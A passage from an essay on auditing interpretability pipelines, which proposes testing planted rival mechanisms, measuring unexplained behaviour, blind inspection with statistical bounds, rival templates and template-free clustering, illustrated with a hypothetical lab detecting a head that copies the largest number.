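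Other comparisons are less reassuring. The InterpBench networks had very small gradients, which may explain why some gradient-based searches did badly on them. Zero-ablating their unassigned parts, which should be irrelevant, changed the output. The networks are also tiny, and each implements only one algorithm, while a language model implements many that share the same parts.

Making a compiled network more realistic can change its mechanism. Lindner and colleagues shortened the list of numbers that the layers of their compiled sorting network read and update, and trained the compressed network to match the original at every layer. It sorted almost perfectly, but its layers' outputs had an average similarity of only about 0.8 to the original's. The original had a separate slot for each possible position, while the compressed network seemed to store the position as a single number, so the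 program no longer described the network exactly.

Lindner and colleagues therefore treat such tests as a minimum requirement, which seems right. A detector that accepts planted rivals is faulty, but one that rejects them all may still accept rivals in trained networks, where several mechanisms can overlap. The lab can reduce this risk by building its rivals with the same architecture and training data as the networks it is auditing.

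### Measure what the template leaves out

The third step is to measure how much of each accepted network's behaviour the template fails to explain. Quirke and colleagues did a version of this when they ablated everything that wasn't on their map of the addition networks. The lab should report the unexplained portion on average and on the inputs where it is largest.

The worst inputs matter because an average can hide a separate part of the model that handles close comparisons, such as 97 against 98. If the four numbers are random and run from 0 to 99, the largest exceeds the second largest by 1 in about 3.9 percent of lists. An explanation that failed on all of those lists and no others would still be right about 96 percent of the time. Sorting the results by the gap between the two largest numbers would reveal the problem. For less obvious cases, the lab can search for inputs on which the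 explanation does worst. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites earlier work in which circuits did poorly on test examples chosen this way.

The lab should also measure how much internal activity remains unexplained. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) show one way to do this with sparse autoencoders. They treated whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct as a separate part of the circuit, called an error term, and measured its effect the same way they measured a feature's. Removing the error terms from the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to, severely disrupted the models' performance. The learned features had therefore missed information that the models needed.

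"Sparse Feature Circuits" studied how Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B make verbs agree with their subjects. Circuits of about 100 parts in Pythia and 500 in Gemma accounted for most of the models' performance. When these were cut to 86 and 223 parts for one type of sentence, to make them small enough to read, their faithfulness was only 0.21 in both models, so the readable circuits explain about a fifth of the behaviour. That figure excludes the early part of each circuit, which the paper didn't evaluate because it depends on specific words.

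The lab can also reverse the test by removing only the parts that the template names. If the rest of the network still finds the largest number, it has another mechanism for the task. Marks and colleagues found that removing a few features was enough to destroy their models' performance, which is good evidence against a complete backup mechanism.

This step is best at finding incomplete templates. It can't rule out a rival explanation that predicts the same outputs. Faithfulness scores also depend on the type of ablation, so the lab should report scores for at least two types.

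### Inspect networks without knowing the verdict

The most informative step, and the slowest, is inspecting networks by hand. The lab draws 60 accepted and 60 rejected networks at random, mixes in 20 planted rivals, and removes anything that shows which group each network came from. Inspectors who haven't seen the detector's results then work out how each network finds the largest number. Unlike the detector, they can report a mechanism that nobody predicted.

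Suppose they find no rival among the 60 accepted networks. This doesn't mean that none of the 800 has one. If a share *p* of accepted networks had rivals, the chance of drawing none in 60 would be (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. This falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 4.9 percent, so the 95 percent upper bound is 39 networks. (Drawing without replacement makes the true bound slightly lower.)

That calculation assumes that inspectors recognise every rival they see, which the planted rivals test. If inspectors recognise only 10 of the 20 planted rivals, the chance of a clean sample becomes (1 − *p*/2)⁶⁰, and the bound doubles. The recognition rate is also uncertain, since 10 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of about 30 percent.

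| Rivals that inspectors recognise | Upper bound on rivals among accepted networks | Number out of 800 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.9% | 39 |
| Half | 9.7% | 78 |
| 30% | 16.2% | 130 |

Checking more networks helps, but slowly. Even with perfect inspectors, the lab would have to check about 250 accepted networks and find no rivals to bring the bound down to 8.

A lab can learn things from rejected networks that it would miss by inspecting only accepted ones. Suppose that, of the 60 rejected networks inspected, 12 have a rival mechanism, 30 copy the largest number with two heads, and 18 remain unexplained. Scaled up to all 200 rejects, this suggests that about 40 have a rival mechanism (plausibly between roughly 22 and 65), about 100 have the template's mechanism in a form the detector missed, and about 60 would remain unexplained. If inspectors recognise only half of all rivals, the number with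 a rival could be nearer 80.

Researchers use blinding in interpretability for other purposes. Khan and colleagues had two people grade 68 descriptions without knowing which agent had written them. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the graders' agreement was 0.83 for descriptions of parts and 0.96 for descriptions of whole tasks. But those graders had a correct answer to compare with, which inspectors of trained networks don't have. Two people should therefore examine each network separately, and the lab should report how often they disagree.

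### Ask a second team for a rival

Inspectors who already know the template may still interpret every network in terms of it. In the fifth step, the lab gives the task and some of the networks to people who haven't worked on the template and asks them to write their own template. Both teams then look for an experiment for which the two templates imply different results, and record their predictions before anyone runs it.

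If the second team proposes that earlier layers tag the largest number, the teams could use the list 12, 97, 5, 40. They would copy the activations that supposedly hold the tag from the position of 97 to the position of 40, and leave the numbers themselves unchanged. The original template predicts that the head still copies 97, while the tag hypothesis predicts that it switches to 40. Ordinary lists can't distinguish the two hypotheses, because the tag would always be at the largest number's position.

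MIB includes a test of this kind for multiple-choice questions. One hypothesis is that part of the model stores the right answer's position, and another is that it stores the answer's letter. Suppose the original question has options A to D, and researchers insert an activation from a question with options P to S, where the right answer is Q, the second option. The model should then answer B if the activation stores a position and Q if it stores a letter. If both questions used A to D, the model should answer B under either hypothesis.

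A lab can also produce rivals on purpose. Chak and Anderson (2026), in *Finding Multiple Interpretations in Datasets*, trained networks on breast-cancer data and penalised each new one for relying on the same genes as earlier ones. They minimised

prediction loss + *α* Σ 1/(1 + *δ*)

where *δ* is the distance between the new network and an earlier one, the sum runs over all the earlier ones, and *α* sets the strength of the penalty. Ten networks trained normally shared nine of their 25 most important genes. Three networks trained with the penalty had no top genes in common with each other, and their test accuracies of 78 to 82 percent were in the normal range.

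The copying-head lab could similarly penalise any head that attends mostly to the largest number. If the network still learns the task, it must use a mechanism that the detector would miss. This would show that another mechanism is possible, but not that any of the original 1,000 networks uses it. Chak and Anderson's result also comes from one small dataset, and they compared which inputs the networks relied on, not how the networks computed their answers.

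A second team helps most when the first team's template is wrong and there is one good alternative. If both templates are wrong, the experiment may still favor one of them. People who have read the same papers may well make the same assumptions, so it helps if the second team uses different methods.

### Group the networks without the template

In the last step, the lab groups the networks by internal structure, without reference to heads that copy numbers, and checks whether the groups match the detector's results.

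Marks and colleagues searched a language model for mechanisms without guessing any in advance. They first used software to sort the model's predictions into thousands of narrow behaviours, such as predicting a comma in a date. For each behaviour, they estimated the effect of every learned feature and error term, kept those above a threshold, and did the same for the connections between them. But their method groups the predictions of one model, and a pipeline also needs to group different models.

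Rai and colleagues grouped prompts by which connections mattered for each one, without using labels for the type of prompt. In a mixture of indirect-object sentences and repeated sequences, each of the seven groups contained prompts from only one task. They also tried the method on the seven pairs of prompt variants where neither variant's circuit had worked on the other. The method put the variants in different groups in all seven pairs, and four pairs showed a clear pattern in which different circuits worked for different variants. Random groups showed this pattern in two pairs. For the less extreme pairs, the method's groups were not consistently better than random ones.

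*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* compares whole networks. It makes altered copies of two networks by changing parts that don't seem to matter, which should leave their mechanisms intact. It then checks whether each network's activations resemble those of its own copies more than those of the other network. The score is 0 if they always do and 1 if there is no difference.

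Among the 600 planted networks, pairs with the same program scored high. Pairs that sorted in different ways averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting and one counting network averaged 0.01. On the indirect-object task, pairs of one GPT-2 and one Pythia model averaged 0.13, compared with 0.73 for pairs within GPT-2 and 0.92 for pairs within Pythia. The low score between families fits earlier findings that the two use different circuits.

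These methods have assumptions of their own:

- Marks and colleagues depend on what their autoencoders learned, and for the automatically found behaviours they measured effects with zero ablation. In MIB's tests, autoencoder features were no better than ordinary neurons for locating variables.
- Rai and colleagues assume that their importance scores reflect the mechanism. They also had to choose the number of groups, and for variants of one task they set it to the number of variants they had written.
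- Comparing whole networks requires knowing which parts don't matter, and for the language models that knowledge came from published circuits. The comparison also looks for similarity that survives a linear transformation, so it might separate two networks that store the same information differently.

A group is therefore only a reason to look more closely. Suppose 55 of the 800 accepted networks form a group, and all 55 have a rival mechanism. If inspectors always recognised it, they would have only about a 1 percent chance of finding no cases in a random sample of 60. If they recognised it half the time, that chance would be about 12 percent, so the clean sample would be much less reassuring. The lab would learn more from inspecting ten networks in this group than from inspecting another ten at random.

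### What researchers have tried

Nobody appears to have run all six steps on one pipeline. For each step, the table gives a published example that comes close and what the example would need to become part of an audit.

| Step | Published example | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Count the exclusions | Zhong and colleagues reported how many networks failed their filter | An explanation of those networks |
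| Test known mechanisms | *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* used six rivals for one task | A template detector run on the rivals |
| Measure the remainder | Quirke and colleagues ablated everything off their map | The same test on every accepted network, and on the worst inputs |
| Inspect blind | Khan and colleagues hid which agent wrote each description | Random samples of accepted and rejected networks |
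| Write a rival | Stander and colleagues challenged the matrix account of permutation networks | Predictions that both teams record in advance |
| Group without a template | Rai and colleagues grouped prompts by importance scores | A comparison with a detector's verdicts |

Compact proofs offer a stricter version of the third step, but Wu and colleagues have used them only on small networks.

Lan and colleagues propose a system for auditing interpretability research in general. Two of them, Quirke and Barez, built the addition pipeline. The system has three parts. A shared online platform would collect replications, failed experiments and criticisms that don't fit into papers, and people could revise them at any time. The community would turn practices that work into guidelines. Auditors would then trace each claim back to the experiments, assumptions and other claims it depends on.

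Their early guidelines include running a method on random networks, testing on random slices of data instead of chosen examples, reporting negative cases, and trying several sets of prompts for activation patching. They compare these to reporting standards in biology, where researchers have agreed on the minimum they must disclose about certain gene experiments.

Lan and colleagues deliberately don't prescribe a protocol. They argue that the field is too young for one, and that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour. The worry about checklists is fair, since a lab could complete all six steps with weak rival mechanisms and careless inspectors. But their published lists of pitfalls don't include failing to test a rival mechanism, and the copying-head detector would do very well on random networks. Guidelines for template pipelines should at least require a pass rate for one serious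 rival.

### What an audit report should state

Readers need enough detail to work out what the pipeline could have missed. The report should state:

- the claim in the narrowest form that the tests support, and any changes to the template or threshold after the lab saw results
- how many networks and inputs each filter removed, and why
- the detector's pass rate for each planted mechanism and negative control, and how the lab built them
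- the unexplained remainder on average and on the worst inputs, with the types of ablation used
- how many accepted, rejected and excluded networks inspectors examined, how often they recognised planted rivals, and the resulting bounds
- the second team's template, both teams' predictions, and the outcome
- any groups that appeared without the template, and which of them nobody has explained

The invented lab might report that 800 of the 1,000 networks it tested passed a detector for a head that copies the largest number. Inspectors checked 60 of the 800 and found no rival mechanism, but up to 78 of the 800 could have one if inspectors recognise half of all rivals. Of the 200 rejected networks, about 100 probably have the same mechanism and at least about 40 probably have a different one. The detector can't show whether the head or an earlier layer finds the largest number, and the lab excluded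 another 250 networks without testing them.
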